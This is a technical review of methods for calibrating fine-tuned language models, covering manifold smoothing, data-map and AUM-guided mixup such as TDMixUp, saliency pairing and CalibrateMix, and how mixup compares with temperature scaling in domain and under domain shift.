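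Kong and colleagues didn't check where their samples lie relative to real texts. They argue that on-manifold samples must be close to the manifold because the radius is small. For off-manifold samples, they rely on earlier research suggesting that adversarial directions point away from the manifold.

*Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* gives some support to the idea of a manifold for text, since it reports isolated clusters and low-dimensional manifolds among the vectors inside models such as BERT. But the method changes the embeddings that enter the network, where each token has one fixed vector. Any small change to these vectors produces something that isn't a real text, so neither kind of sample exactly matches real data.

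Both samples are also very close to the original text. A word embedding in BERT usually has a length between 1 and 1.5. The on-manifold step moves it by about 0.002 and the off-manifold step by about 0.02, or roughly 2% of its length. Replacing each moved vector with the nearest word in the vocabulary would almost certainly turn both samples back into the original text. An off-manifold sample made from a message about hockey is still much closer to that message than to a film review.

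Ordinary training already involves larger changes. Kong and colleagues used BERT's standard dropout, which sets a random tenth of the values to zero and scales up the rest. This changes an embedding by about a third of its length. But an adversarial step can change the prediction far more than random noise of the same size, because it moves all 115,200 coordinates in directions that raise the loss.

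The results for different radii also don't fit the names "on-manifold" and "off-manifold" well. On 15 newsgroups, the on-manifold term had its lowest ECE at a radius of 0.01, ten times the default radius for off-manifold samples. Kong and colleagues note that the on-manifold radius doesn't have to be the smaller one. A distance of 0.001 could be enough to leave the manifold in an adversarial direction while a point ten times further away in another direction is still on it, but nobody has shown this.

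Described more cautiously, the method softens labels near real texts and lowers confidence in adversarial directions. This doesn't explain why training so close to newsgroup messages lowers confidence on film reviews. Perhaps the entropy reward keeps the classifier from relying on patterns that a small perturbation can reverse, and unfamiliar texts match the remaining patterns less often. Or it may just lower confidence in general. Comparing AUROC with and without the entropy reward would help distinguish these explanations, since AUROC doesn't change if confidence falls by the same amount on every text.

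### The rerun under domain shift

Kong and colleagues tested their method only on texts from the training classes and from unseen classes. Park and Caragea (2022) tested it under domain shift in *A Data Cartography based MixUp for Pre-trained Language Models*, as a baseline for TDMixUp, their own method for choosing which examples to mix. They fine-tuned BERT on SNLI, Quora question pairs and SWAG for at most three epochs, then tested it on the same sources and on MNLI, TwitterPPDB (judging whether two tweets mean the same thing) and HellaSWAG. The results for plain BERT come from Desai and Durrett, and those for the method of Kong and colleagues are averages over five runs.

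| Test data | Source | BERT: accuracy | ECE | With the method: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Same | 90.04% | 2.54% | 89.25% | 2.16% |
| Quora pairs | Same | 90.27% | 2.71% | 90.24% | 5.22% |
| SWAG | Same | 79.40% | 2.49% | 79.44% | 1.10% |
| MNLI | New | 73.52% | 7.09% | 64.90% | 17.75% |
| TwitterPPDB | New | 87.63% | 8.51% | 74.51% | 11.83% |
| HellaSWAG | New | 34.48% | 12.62% | 32.51% | 31.61% |

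On familiar sources, ECE fell on two datasets and rose on one. BERT was already well calibrated there, so the method had much less overconfidence to correct than on the newsgroup data. On new sources, ECE rose on all three datasets, and accuracy fell by 8.6 points on MNLI and 13.1 on TwitterPPDB. The differences are too large to be chance variation between runs, since the standard deviation was at most 2.8 points overall and at most 1.1 on TwitterPPDB, where ECE rose least.

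Such a large loss of accuracy is hard to explain, because accuracy barely changed on the familiar sources and the samples stay very close to the training texts if the rerun used the default radii. Mixing word embeddings also did badly on MNLI, with an accuracy of 69.2% and an ECE of 19.5%, but it left accuracy on TwitterPPDB almost unchanged. The rerun may have used unsuitable settings, or the classifier may have come to depend more on patterns specific to its training source.

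The rerun may also have left out half of the method. Park and Caragea describe the method as "MixUp for Calibration" and say it creates samples using the cosine distance between texts in the feature space. That fits the on-manifold term, but they don't mention off-manifold samples or an entropy reward, and they don't give the radii. Their results are therefore a warning about at least the on-manifold term, but may not apply to the complete method.

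The HellaSWAG result suggests that the off-manifold term was missing or had little effect, because an effective entropy reward should have reduced the model's overconfidence. The task has four options, so confidence can't fall below 25%, and with an accuracy of 32.5%, average confidence can be at most 7.5 points too low. Overconfidence must therefore account for at least 12 of the 31.6 points of ECE, and probably accounts for nearly all of them. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 64%.

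Even the complete method might not do well under domain shift, because the right level of confidence is higher there than for texts from unseen classes. Suppose BERT had learned to give each of the three MNLI classes a probability close to one third whenever a text looked unfamiliar. That would be ideal for texts from unseen classes, but plain BERT still gets 73.5% of the MNLI examples right, so its confidence there would be about 40 points too low. To be calibrated in both cases, a classifier has to distinguish unfamiliar texts that belong to one of its classes from texts that belong to none. Neither term trains it to do that, since every artificial point starts from a familiar text and all off-manifold samples have the same target.

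### Later use

Combining the two terms doesn't seem to have become a standard way to calibrate language models. The Ecosyste.ms page for the code lists three forks and no updates by Kong and colleagues after 2020. Researchers have continued to smooth language models with small perturbations, including in 2025, but mainly to improve accuracy and robustness rather than calibration. Rewarding entropy at adversarial points is harder to reconcile with work on robustness, which usually aims to keep the model's answer correct.

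## Choosing which examples to mix

Ordinary mixup picks each example's partner at random, and so does Kong and colleagues' smoothing method. In 2022, Park and Caragea proposed two methods that instead pair examples the network learned easily with examples it learned with difficulty. Both methods lowered BERT's ECE on all six test sets. The pairing may not be the cause, because the methods also change which examples the network trains on and how much weight the mixtures get.

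### Why random pairs may be a poor choice

If BERT already classifies 90% of its training examples correctly, 81% of random pairs contain two correctly classified examples. With three equally common classes, as in SNLI, about a third of pairs also share a label. A mixture of two easy examples from the same class has an ordinary one-hot label, so the network probably learns little from it.

Random pairing also spreads labelling errors. If a positive review is labelled "negative", every mixture that includes it has a partly wrong label, even if mixing would otherwise do no harm.

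The distance between the two examples may matter too. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* argues that a mixed label is more likely to be wrong when the two examples are far apart, because more of the line between them passes through regions that belong to neither class. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, mixing only pairs closer than the median distance in each batch gave better calibration than mixing only the more distant pairs. The paper proposes keeping the random pairs but mixing dissimilar ones less, by drawing λ closer to 0 or 1.

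According to theoretical work cited in the same paper, much of the benefit of selective pairing under distribution shift comes from resampling. Restricting the pairs changes how often each kind of example appears in training, which can help even without any mixing. A fair test of a pairing rule therefore has to use the same training examples with and without the rule.

### Data maps

Pairing examples by difficulty requires a way to measure it. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) introduced one in *Dataset Cartography*. They fine-tune a model on the whole training set and record, after each epoch, the probability it gives to each example's true class. For one example with probabilities p₁ to p_E over E epochs, they compute

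μ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_E) / E

σ = √{[(p₁ − μ)² + … + (p_E − μ)²] / E}

They call μ "confidence", but it is the average probability of the true class, which may not be the class the model predicts. The standard deviation σ is the example's variability. Plotting μ against σ gives a data map with three regions:

- Easy examples have a high average and low variability. The model gets them right from early on, and they make up most of the data.
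- Ambiguous examples have high variability, because the model's probability for the true class changes a lot between epochs.
- Hard examples have a low average and low variability. The model keeps getting them wrong, often because the label itself is wrong.

Swayamdipta and colleagues then trained RoBERTa-large on selected subsets, each a third of SNLI. They tested it on SNLI and on NLI Diagnostics, a separate collection of inference problems. The table gives the best accuracy of three runs.

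| Training data | SNLI | NLI Diagnostics |
|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 92.0% | 61.8% |
| Random third | 91.3% | 60.4% |
| Hard third | 91.8% | 62.0% |
| Ambiguous third | 92.2% | 63.5% |

Training on the ambiguous third worked slightly better than training on the full dataset, especially on the new source. But a model may not be able to learn from ambiguous examples alone. On WinoGrande, a task about what a missing word refers to, training failed when Swayamdipta and colleagues used less than the most ambiguous quarter of the data. It succeeded after they replaced some of those examples with easy ones. This is the main reason for combining ambiguous and easy examples, although the experiments measured accuracy, not calibration.

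### Area under the margin

Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a related measure, the area under the margin (AUM), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*. An example's margin is its true-class logit minus the largest other logit, and its AUM is the average margin over the training epochs. The invented SNLI example below has the true class "entailment", meaning the second sentence follows from the first.

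| Epoch | Entailment logit | Neutral logit | Contradiction logit | Margin | Probability of entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.8 | −1.0 | 1.2 | 74% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.3 | −1.5 | 3.2 | 95% |

The AUM is (−0.5 + 1.2 + 3.2) / 3 = 1.3. On a data map, the same example has an average true-class probability of 68% and a variability of 0.26. This makes the example fairly ambiguous, since variability over three epochs can't exceed 0.47.

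AUM can rank examples even when their probabilities are all near 100%, because margins have no upper limit. A mislabelled example tends to have a low or negative AUM. If someone has labelled a picture of a bird "dog", training on correctly labelled birds pushes the network toward "bird", and it can learn to predict "dog" only by memorizing that picture.

To choose an AUM cutoff, Pleiss and colleagues assign N / (c + 1) randomly chosen examples to a fake extra class, where N is the number of examples and c is the number of real classes. The network can learn the fake class only by memorizing its members, so their AUMs resemble those of real labelling errors. They then discard every example outside the fake class whose AUM is at or below that class's 99th percentile. On CIFAR-100, this removed 13% of the training images and lowered the error rate by 1.2 points.

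### TDMixUp

Park and Caragea combined the two measures in TDMixUp, named after training dynamics. The method has five steps:

1. Fine-tune BERT on the full training set for up to three epochs and build a data map.
2. Keep the easiest third and the most ambiguous third of the examples, and drop the rest.
3. Add deliberately mislabelled examples to the easy third, fine-tune another BERT on it, and remove easy examples with a low AUM.
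4. Fine-tune a new BERT, pairing random examples from the filtered easy set with random examples from the ambiguous set. Average their feature vectors and labels, with λ drawn from a Beta(0.4, 0.4) distribution.
5. Train on the original examples from both sets as well as the mixtures.

On SNLI, the filter in step 3 shrank the easy set from 33% to 20% of the training data, discarding about 40% of the examples that BERT had learned most easily. It is unlikely that so many had wrong labels. Park and Caragea give the example of a sentence about two wrestlers, followed by one about two women shopping. The pair is labeled "contradiction", but they consider "neutral" correct. The original label is defensible, though, because SNLI's annotators wrote contradictions as captions that were definitely false for the same photograph.

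Park and Caragea also mislabel examples differently from the original procedure. Pleiss and colleagues assign only a non-existent class, because randomly switching between real classes might accidentally correct an error. Park and Caragea switch labels among the real classes too. Filtering the easy set lowered ECE on all six test sets. Filtering the ambiguous set raised ECE on SNLI from 0.7% to 7.1%, so they left that set unfiltered.

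Park and Caragea (2022) tested the pairing by comparing TDMixUp with random pairing. ECE was lower with TDMixUp: 1.22% against 1.70% on SNLI, 2.91% against 6.89% on MNLI and 9.45% against 15.87% on HellaSWAG. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the pairing, because the random pairs came from the two unfiltered thirds while TDMixUp used the filtered data, as the instructions for their released code confirm. Their other results allow a fairer comparison. In the first three columns below, BERT trains on the same two unfiltered thirds.

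| Test data | No mixup | Random pairs | Easy–ambiguous pairs | Easy–ambiguous pairs, filtered (TDMixUp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.64% | 1.70% | 2.39% | 1.22% |
| Quora pairs | 1.35% | 3.06% | 1.89% | 1.53% |
| SWAG | 2.51% | 4.51% | 4.21% | 2.16% |
| MNLI | 3.46% | 6.89% | 5.84% | 2.91% |
| TwitterPPDB | 8.04% | 6.53% | 6.48% | 6.08% |
| HellaSWAG | 9.68% | 15.87% | 10.54% | 9.45% |

On the same data, guided pairing had lower ECE than random pairing on all six test sets except SNLI, but the difference was large only on HellaSWAG. Adding the filter then lowered ECE on all six, by almost three points on MNLI. The filter therefore seems to matter at least as much as the pairing.

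Mixup contributed less than the choice of data. Without the filter, guided mixup had higher ECE than no mixup on four of the six test sets. Full TDMixUp was clearly better than no mixup only on SNLI and TwitterPPDB. These results fit the resampling explanation at least in part, but none show how the filtered data would perform without mixup.

Without mixup, calibration depended strongly on which third of the examples BERT was trained on. With only the easy third, its ECE was 16.2% on SNLI and 36.7% on MNLI, probably because few of those examples discouraged high confidence. With only the ambiguous third, its ECE was 0.74% on SNLI, lower than with TDMixUp, but 10.73% on MNLI, higher than the 7.1% after training on all of SNLI.

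### Pairing by AUM and saliency

In their other 2022 paper, Park and Caragea keep all the training data and choose two partners for each example:

1. Fine-tune the model once, compute every example's AUM, and split the training set at the median.
2. Start a new training run. For each example, compute a "saliency map" from the gradient of its loss.
3. In the other half of the data, find the examples whose saliency maps have the highest and lowest cosine similarity to this one.
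4. Mix the example's final vector and label with those of each partner, drawing λ from a Beta(0.4, 0.4) distribution.
5. Add up the three losses, with a weight of 0.8 for the original example and 0.1 for each mixture.

They expect the similar partner to improve calibration on the original source and the dissimilar partner to improve it on new sources. The high-AUM half is meant to be easy and the low-AUM half hard or ambiguous, but a median split separates them only loosely. For BERT on Quora question pairs, the median AUM was 4.4. With two classes, a constant margin of 4.4 means a true-class probability of 98.8%, so the "hard" half includes many examples that BERT gets right with high confidence.

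Park and Caragea tested the method by removing one part at a time. They replaced the AUM-based split with a random one, and the saliency-based choice of partners with two random picks from the other half. The table gives ECE before temperature scaling.

| Model | Version | SNLI | Quora pairs | SWAG | MNLI | TwitterPPDB | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Full method | 1.85% | 1.70% | 2.09% | 2.26% | 5.37% | 4.26% |
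| BERT | No AUM | 2.74% | 4.43% | 2.15% | 7.74% | 9.08% | 11.45% |
| BERT | No saliency | 2.34% | 5.97% | 4.19% | 9.51% | 6.03% | 7.91% |
| BERT | No dissimilar partner | 0.60% | 1.51% | 4.33% | 4.91% | 8.33% | 12.60% |
| BERT | No similar partner | 3.76% | 2.88% | 5.58% | 8.38% | 7.67% | 18.91% |
| RoBERTa | Full method | 1.28% | 2.18% | 1.12% | 1.37% | 3.96% | 1.86% |
| RoBERTa | No AUM | 5.18% | 3.59% | 2.31% | 11.29% | 8.09% | 12.46% |
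| RoBERTa | No saliency | 2.91% | 0.98% | 1.41% | 4.80% | 6.92% | 6.82% |
| RoBERTa | No dissimilar partner | 2.01% | 2.98% | 2.52% | 6.69% | 5.17% | 11.39% |
| RoBERTa | No similar partner | 2.69% | 5.14% | 3.10% | 2.01% | 10.43% | 7.87% |

Removing a part of the method raised ECE in 45 of the 48 comparisons and lowered it in the other three. ECE fell when BERT was trained without the dissimilar partner on SNLI (from 1.85% to 0.60%) and on Quora pairs, and when RoBERTa was trained without saliency on Quora pairs.

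The dissimilar partner seems to do roughly what Park and Caragea intended. Removing it raised ECE on every new source but had mixed effects on the original ones. The similar partner fits its intended role less well. For BERT, removing it raised ECE most on MNLI and HellaSWAG, both new sources.

The main results of Park and Caragea show that the full method in this comparison also includes label smoothing. If the reduced versions didn't include it, each row differs from the full method in two ways. But label smoothing wouldn't explain the largest differences. Without it, the full method's ECE for BERT ranged from 1.3% on SNLI to 5.7% on TwitterPPDB, still well below that of most of the reduced versions on new sources.

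The results for random pairing are also less stable than they appear in the tables. With random final-vector mixing, BERT had an ECE of 1.5% on SNLI and 3.0% on Quora pairs in the TDMixUp paper, but 3.2% and 8.6% in the saliency paper, even though the two papers describe nearly identical settings. The saliency method's 1.3% on SNLI without label smoothing barely improves on the 1.5% for random mixing in the TDMixUp paper.

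### What the saliency map measures

SSMix computes saliency from the word embeddings, so each word gets its own score. Park and Caragea instead take the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, which gives one number per class and none per word. For an example whose true class is y, cross-entropy is

L = −log p_y = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)) − z_y

Differentiating with respect to the logit of class k gives

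∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − yₖ

where yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The saliency map is the list of absolute values, so it contains 1 − p_y for the true class and pₖ for every other class. It depends only on the predicted probabilities and the label. Two texts with no words in common can have identical maps.

With two classes, the measure is useless because every pair of examples gets the same similarity. The probability of the wrong class is 1 − p_y, so both numbers in the map are the same. If the model gives the true class 95%, the map is (0.05, 0.05), and if it gives the true class 30%, the map is (0.7, 0.7). These vectors point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1. On Quora question pairs, which has two classes, the choice of partner therefore depends on rounding errors or on the order of the data.

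Nothing in the published algorithm avoids this problem. Label smoothing doesn't help, because the smoothed label still adds up to one and the two gradients still have equal size. Taking the gradient with respect to BERT's final vector wouldn't help either. With a linear classification layer, that gradient is

(p₁ − y₁)(w₁ − w₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are the layer's weights for the two classes. Every example's gradient is then a multiple of the same vector. The gradient would have to go further back, for instance to the word embeddings, to carry information about the text that could distinguish partners. The publication page for the paper by Park and Caragea lists no code, so it is unclear how they broke ties or whether their program followed the description.

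The ablation results on Quora pairs are hard to reconcile with the description. If saliency can't distinguish between partners, choosing them at random should change little, but it raised ECE from 1.70% to 5.97% for BERT and lowered it from 2.18% to 0.98% for RoBERTa. Perhaps the tie-breaking rule gave many examples the same partner, or results vary more between training runs than the averages suggest.

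With three classes, the map does contain some information. Here are three invented SNLI examples, with the classes in the order entailment, neutral, contradiction.

| True class | Predicted probabilities | Saliency map | Similarity to the first example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.10, 0.08, 0.02 | 1 |
| Entailment | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 1 |
| Neutral | 0.01, 0.69, 0.30 | 0.01, 0.31, 0.30 | 0.57 |

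The model is far less sure about the second example than the first, but their maps point in the same direction because the remaining probability divides between the other classes in the same ratio. The third example is dissimilar because the model splits its probability mainly between neutral and contradiction. With three classes, the map least similar to that of an entailment example always belongs to an example whose probability is split between the other two classes, unless the model gives one of those classes no probability for the entailment example.

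On SNLI, the similar partner will usually have the same label as the original example and the dissimilar partner a different one. Mixtures with the similar partner therefore mostly keep a one-hot label, and nearly all the label softening comes from mixtures with the dissimilar partner, whose loss has a weight of only 0.1. With α = 0.4, the larger share of a mixed label averages 84%, so overall the method moves less than 2% of the label weight to another class. That may be about right for BERT on SNLI, where ECE was only 2.5% to begin with. Drawing one random partner from the same class and one from a different class might work just as well, but Park and Caragea did not test this.

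On SWAG, the four "classes" are only the positions of the answer options. Two questions have similar maps if, say, the correct answer is the second option and the most tempting wrong answer is the third for both. The method therefore can't use this similarity to determine what the questions have in common.

### Guided mixing in a teacher model

Later work has reused the split by difficulty. *Self-Evolution Learning for Mixup* (2023) uses the AUM split as a baseline for classification with ten labelled texts per class, but measures accuracy rather than calibration. SFTMix applies a split by confidence to models that generate text. *Calibrating Student Models for Emotion-related Tasks* (Hosseini and Caragea, 2022) is the most direct follow-up on calibration.

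They apply guided mixing to knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns from both the true labels and the probabilities predicted by a teacher model trained earlier. In their main experiments, teacher and student have the same architecture. The teacher trains on all the original examples plus mixtures of easy and ambiguous ones, and the student trains without mixup. Unlike TDMixUp, the method has no AUM filter and keeps the hard examples, although it doesn't mix them.

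Hosseini and Caragea trained models on GoEmotions (emotions in Reddit comments), Yelp (sentiment in reviews) and EPITOME (empathy in messages). For each task, they also tested on data from a new source. The table gives RoBERTa's ECE, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | GoEmotions | Yelp | EPITOME | New source: emotion | New source: sentiment | New source: empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
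| No mixup | 4.15% | 1.23% | 4.08% | 5.52% | 3.05% | 6.71% |
| Random mixup | 2.31% | 1.28% | 4.19% | 5.65% | 3.13% | 6.82% |
| Guided mixup | 1.57% | 0.32% | 2.61% | 2.20% | 1.92% | 3.12% |
| Student, teacher without mixup | 1.78% | 0.55% | 2.93% | 5.34% | 2.51% | 4.32% |
| Student, teacher with random mixup | 1.85% | 0.75% | 3.46% | 5.62% | 2.66% | 4.69% |
| Student, teacher with guided mixup | 1.30% | 0.21% | 0.98% | 2.03% | 1.72% | 2.29% |

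Guided mixup had lower ECE than random mixup in all 24 comparisons across BERT and RoBERTa, with and without distillation. It also raised accuracy, from 42.2% to 48.3% for RoBERTa on emotion data from a new source. Training the teacher with random mixup made the student's calibration slightly worse on every test set.

These results are stronger evidence for guided pairing than the TDMixUp experiments, because every method trains on all the original examples. But Hosseini and Caragea describe standard mixup as mixing inputs, while their own method mixes final vectors. If their baseline followed that description, some of the difference may come from where the mixing happens. In Park and Caragea's experiments, random mixing of final vectors usually gave lower ECE than random mixing of word embeddings.

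### CalibrateMix for images with few labels

*CalibrateMix* (Rahman, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) brought guided pairing to semi-supervised image classification, where only a few images have labels and the network trains on the rest using its own predictions, called pseudo-labels. Overconfidence is especially harmful here because the network may train on its mistakes as if they were correct. On CIFAR-100, two existing methods, FixMatch and FlexMatch, were less than 65% accurate on predictions with over 90% confidence.

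CalibrateMix splits the labelled and unlabelled images in each batch at their median difficulty, then pairs easy labelled images with hard unlabelled ones and hard labelled images with easy unlabelled ones. It never mixes two images with pseudo-labels, since both labels might be wrong. Difficulty is measured by AUM for labelled images and by a running average of the margin, calculated with the pseudo-label, for unlabelled ones. The method picks each image's partner at random from the most dissimilar 5% of the candidates.

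Rahman and colleagues compared CalibrateMix with random mixup on four image collections, using three semi-supervised methods and different numbers of labels. CalibrateMix had lower ECE in 26 of 30 comparisons. The improvement was sometimes large. With SoftMatch and four labels per class on STL-10, ECE fell from 21.7% to 12.4%. But guided pairing couldn't make up for a severe shortage of labels. With FixMatch and four labels per class on CIFAR-100, ECE was 38.1% with random mixup and still 35.4% with CalibrateMix. With SoftMatch on CIFAR-100, label smoothing alone gave lower ECE than CalibrateMix at all three label counts.

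Rahman and colleagues' experiments with SoftMatch and four labels per class suggest that mixing labelled images only with unlabelled ones matters more than choosing dissimilar partners. On CIFAR-100, ECE was 23.1% with the full method and 23.3% when partners were chosen at random from the other group. It rose to 30.6% when labelled images were also mixed with each other, and unlabelled images with each other. On STL-10, ignoring dissimilarity raised ECE from 12.4% to 16.8%, but the standard deviation over three runs was 4 points.

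### The cost of measuring difficulty

A data map or a set of AUMs requires a training run before the main one. Swayamdipta and colleagues equate the extra computation with training one model on the dataset. Hosseini and Caragea call the overhead small but list it as a limitation. In fine-tuning, the preliminary run is about as long as the main one, so it roughly doubles the computation.

TDMixUp needs a third training run for its filter. On SNLI, each run lasts up to three epochs. The data map uses all the examples, the filter a third of them, and the final run 53%. If every run lasts three epochs and the final one reuses each text's vector for its mixture, the method takes about 1.9 times the compute of ordinary fine-tuning. Park and Caragea present the smaller training set as an advantage, but only the final run uses it, and the method still needs labels for the full dataset.

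The saliency method needs two full training runs plus the search for partners. As written, its algorithm compares each SNLI example with all of the roughly 275,000 examples in the other half, using saliency maps that change whenever the model's weights do. A practical version would have to store old predictions or search within a batch. CalibrateMix updates its margins during training, so it needs no preliminary run, and it searches only the current batch.

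A practitioner can compute one data map and reuse it when trying different values of α. Reusing it for a different model is riskier, because Swayamdipta and colleagues found that an example's region can change with the architecture. Maps also differ between runs of the same model, so an example near the boundary between easy and ambiguous could end up on either side. On WinoGrande, the average correlation between runs with different random starts was at least 0.75 for both μ and σ.

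## Mixup compared with temperature scaling, in domain and under domain shift

Guided mixup roughly doubles the computation needed for fine-tuning, while temperature scaling takes seconds because it works on stored logits. Mixup is therefore worth the extra computation only if it improves something that a fitted temperature can't. It mostly doesn't on text from the same source as the training data. Guided mixup has usually done better than temperature scaling on text from a new source, but the evidence comes from a few experiments with inconsistent baselines.

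### A fair comparison

A fair comparison should evaluate models trained with and without mixup, each before and after temperature scaling, because comparing only the unscaled models can be misleading. In *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a 110-layer network on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class image dataset. Its ECE was 20.7% without mixup and 5.0% with mixup at α = 1. After temperature scaling, the network trained without mixup had the lower ECE, at 1.4% compared with 2.3%. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* also warns that the ranking of methods can change once each has a fitted temperature.

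All four models should also use the same held-out data. This matters most under domain shift, because a temperature fitted on examples from the new source will nearly always give better calibration than one fitted on the original source, whatever the training method.

A comparison of the two methods should report accuracy as well as ECE, because mixup can change accuracy and temperature scaling can't. In the Tiny-ImageNet example, mixup lowered accuracy from 48.5% to 42.6%, so the temperature-scaled network trained without mixup was better on both measures.

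### Why mixup can leave less for scaling to correct

Wang and colleagues compared mixup with ordinary training on four image datasets, using four network sizes and three values of α. Mixup had lower ECE in nearly 60% of the comparisons before temperature scaling, but higher ECE in about 82% after it. The table shows the 110-layer network's ECE before and after scaling.

| Images | No mixup | Mixup, α = 0.1 | Mixup, α = 1 |
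|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2.43% → 0.75% | 2.46% → 1.08% | 13.8% → 1.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.78% → 0.83% | 2.55% → 1.08% | 10.5% → 0.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.9% → 2.64% | 5.95% → 1.37% | 7.50% → 3.02% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20.7% → 1.36% | 9.76% → 1.55% | 4.98% → 2.26% |

The differences in ECE after scaling are mostly well under a point, so mixup does little harm compared with the calibration error that scaling removes. Most of the cases where mixup lowered scaled ECE were on CIFAR-100, where α = 0.1 lowered it for all four networks. Mixup also tended to raise scaled ECE when Wang and colleagues picked the best temperature on the test set itself, so a poorly chosen temperature doesn't explain the pattern. Their closest experiment to fine-tuning BERT was fine-tuning two pretrained networks on Tiny-ImageNet, where mixup raised scaled ECE in five of six comparisons.

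To find the cause, they split mixup into two parts. They first relabel each pair so that λ is at least 0.5, which makes x₁ the dominant example. The mixture is then

x′ = x̄ + λ̄(x₁ − x̄) + noise

y′ = ȳ + λ̄(y₁ − ȳ) + noise

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the training set, λ̄ is the average of λ, and both noise terms average to zero. One part of mixup therefore shrinks every input and label toward the average, and the other adds random variation. If λ was uniform before the relabelling, λ̄ is 0.75. With three equally common classes, the shrinking turns the label (1, 0, 0) into (0.83, 0.08, 0.08), which is label smoothing.

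Wang and colleagues suspected that the shrunken labels were the cause, and tested this with four variants of mixup. The table shows the change from ordinary training in percentage points, averaged over the four networks. ECE is measured after temperature scaling.

| Variant | Labels | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup, α = 1 | Soft | +0.13 | +0.10 | +1.53 | +3.55 |
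| Shrinking only | Soft | +0.91 | +2.24 | −1.01 | −3.92 |
| Mixed labels, unmixed images | Soft | +0.78 | +1.56 | −0.21 | +1.50 |
| Mixing within a class | One-hot | −0.11 | −0.69 | +0.08 | −1.12 |
| Mixed images, one original label | One-hot | −0.21 | −0.53 | +0.64 | +0.18 |

Both variants with one-hot labels had lower ECE than ordinary training, while both variants that isolate the soft labels had higher ECE. Thulasidasan and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Most of mixup's calibration benefit disappeared when they gave mixed images one-hot labels, but they didn't apply temperature scaling to those networks. Soft labels reduce overconfidence, which temperature scaling can also do, but they seem to remove information that temperature scaling would need.

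To see how that could happen, suppose a classifier gets 99% of easy reviews right and 70% of hard ones. Calibrated logit gaps would be 4.6 and 0.85. An overconfident classifier might have gaps twice as large, 9.2 and 1.7, and dividing both by a temperature of 2 would correct them. Now suppose that soft labels have pushed the gaps closer together, to 3 and 2. A single temperature divides both gaps by the same number, so it can't restore their original ratio. With equal numbers of easy and hard reviews, the temperature with the lowest cross-entropy is about 1.3, which gives confidences of 91% and 82%. The classifier is then underconfident on the easy reviews by 8 points and overconfident on the hard ones by 12, for an ECE of about 10%.

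In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report similar results for other ways of measuring calibration error. They also tried histogram binning instead of temperature scaling, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of similar predictions on held-out data, and mixup had lower ECE than ordinary training in only 3 of 18 comparisons. However, test cross-entropy after temperature scaling was slightly lower on average with mixup on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, because higher accuracy also lowers cross-entropy.

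### Training on recovered outputs

Wang and colleagues' remedy keeps the mixed inputs but trains on one-hot labels. It mixes the same two examples twice, with weights λ₁ and λ₂, and runs both mixtures through the network. If the logits change in a straight line between the two examples, the logits of the mixtures, z₁ and z₂, are enough to recover those of the originals:

a = [(1 − λ₂)z₁ − (1 − λ₁)z₂] / (λ₁ − λ₂)

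b = [λ₁z₂ − λ₂z₁] / (λ₁ − λ₂)

The loss compares a and b with the original labels. For example, if the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the mixtures have logit gaps of 2.2 and −0.8, the recovered gaps are 3.2 and −1.8. Dividing by λ₁ − λ₂ magnifies any error when the two weights are close, so the most accurate version keeps them at least 0.5 apart.

That version, which also mixes and separates the vectors inside the network, raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.4 on CIFAR-100. Its scaled ECE was lower than that of ordinary training by 0.04 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.53 on CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues also tried recovering outputs at test time, averaging 15 mixtures per image, but an ordinary ensemble with the same number of predictions did at least as well.

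The remedy would amount to ordinary fine-tuning under the most common way of mixing text, which mixes the final vectors. The classification layer is linear, so the recovered logits are exactly those of the two original texts, and the model would be trained on them with one-hot labels. A text version of the remedy would have to mix word embeddings or vectors at a middle layer instead.

### When temperature scaling fails

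In *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, Chidambaram and Ge prove that a network can be beyond the help of any temperature, while a form of mixup still gives reasonable probabilities. Their negative result rests on three assumptions:

- The classes are about equally common, and many of them overlap with a few others, so that the same input could belong to more than one class.
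- The network fits every training example by a wide margin. The true-class logit exceeds all the others by more than log K, where K is the number of classes, and the other logits are close together.
- The logits barely change in a small neighbourhood around the training examples.

Suppose there are 20 topics, and two of them overlap so that a message is equally likely to belong to either. The right prediction is 50% for each. But the network has memorized a nearby training message from one of the two, so it gives that topic a logit of 10 and the other 19 topics a logit of 0. The temperature that lowers the memorized topic to 50% leaves only 2.6% for the other plausible topic, the same as for each unrelated one, because classes with equal logits have equal probabilities at every temperature.

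Chidambaram and Ge measure the error as the average KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities. Even if T were chosen using the true probabilities, this error would grow at least in proportion to log K. With many classes, the scaled network is no better than random guessing by this measure. ECE can be low despite this error because it is computed only from the predicted class. In the example, the network would be 50% confident and right half the time, so its ECE on these messages would be zero.

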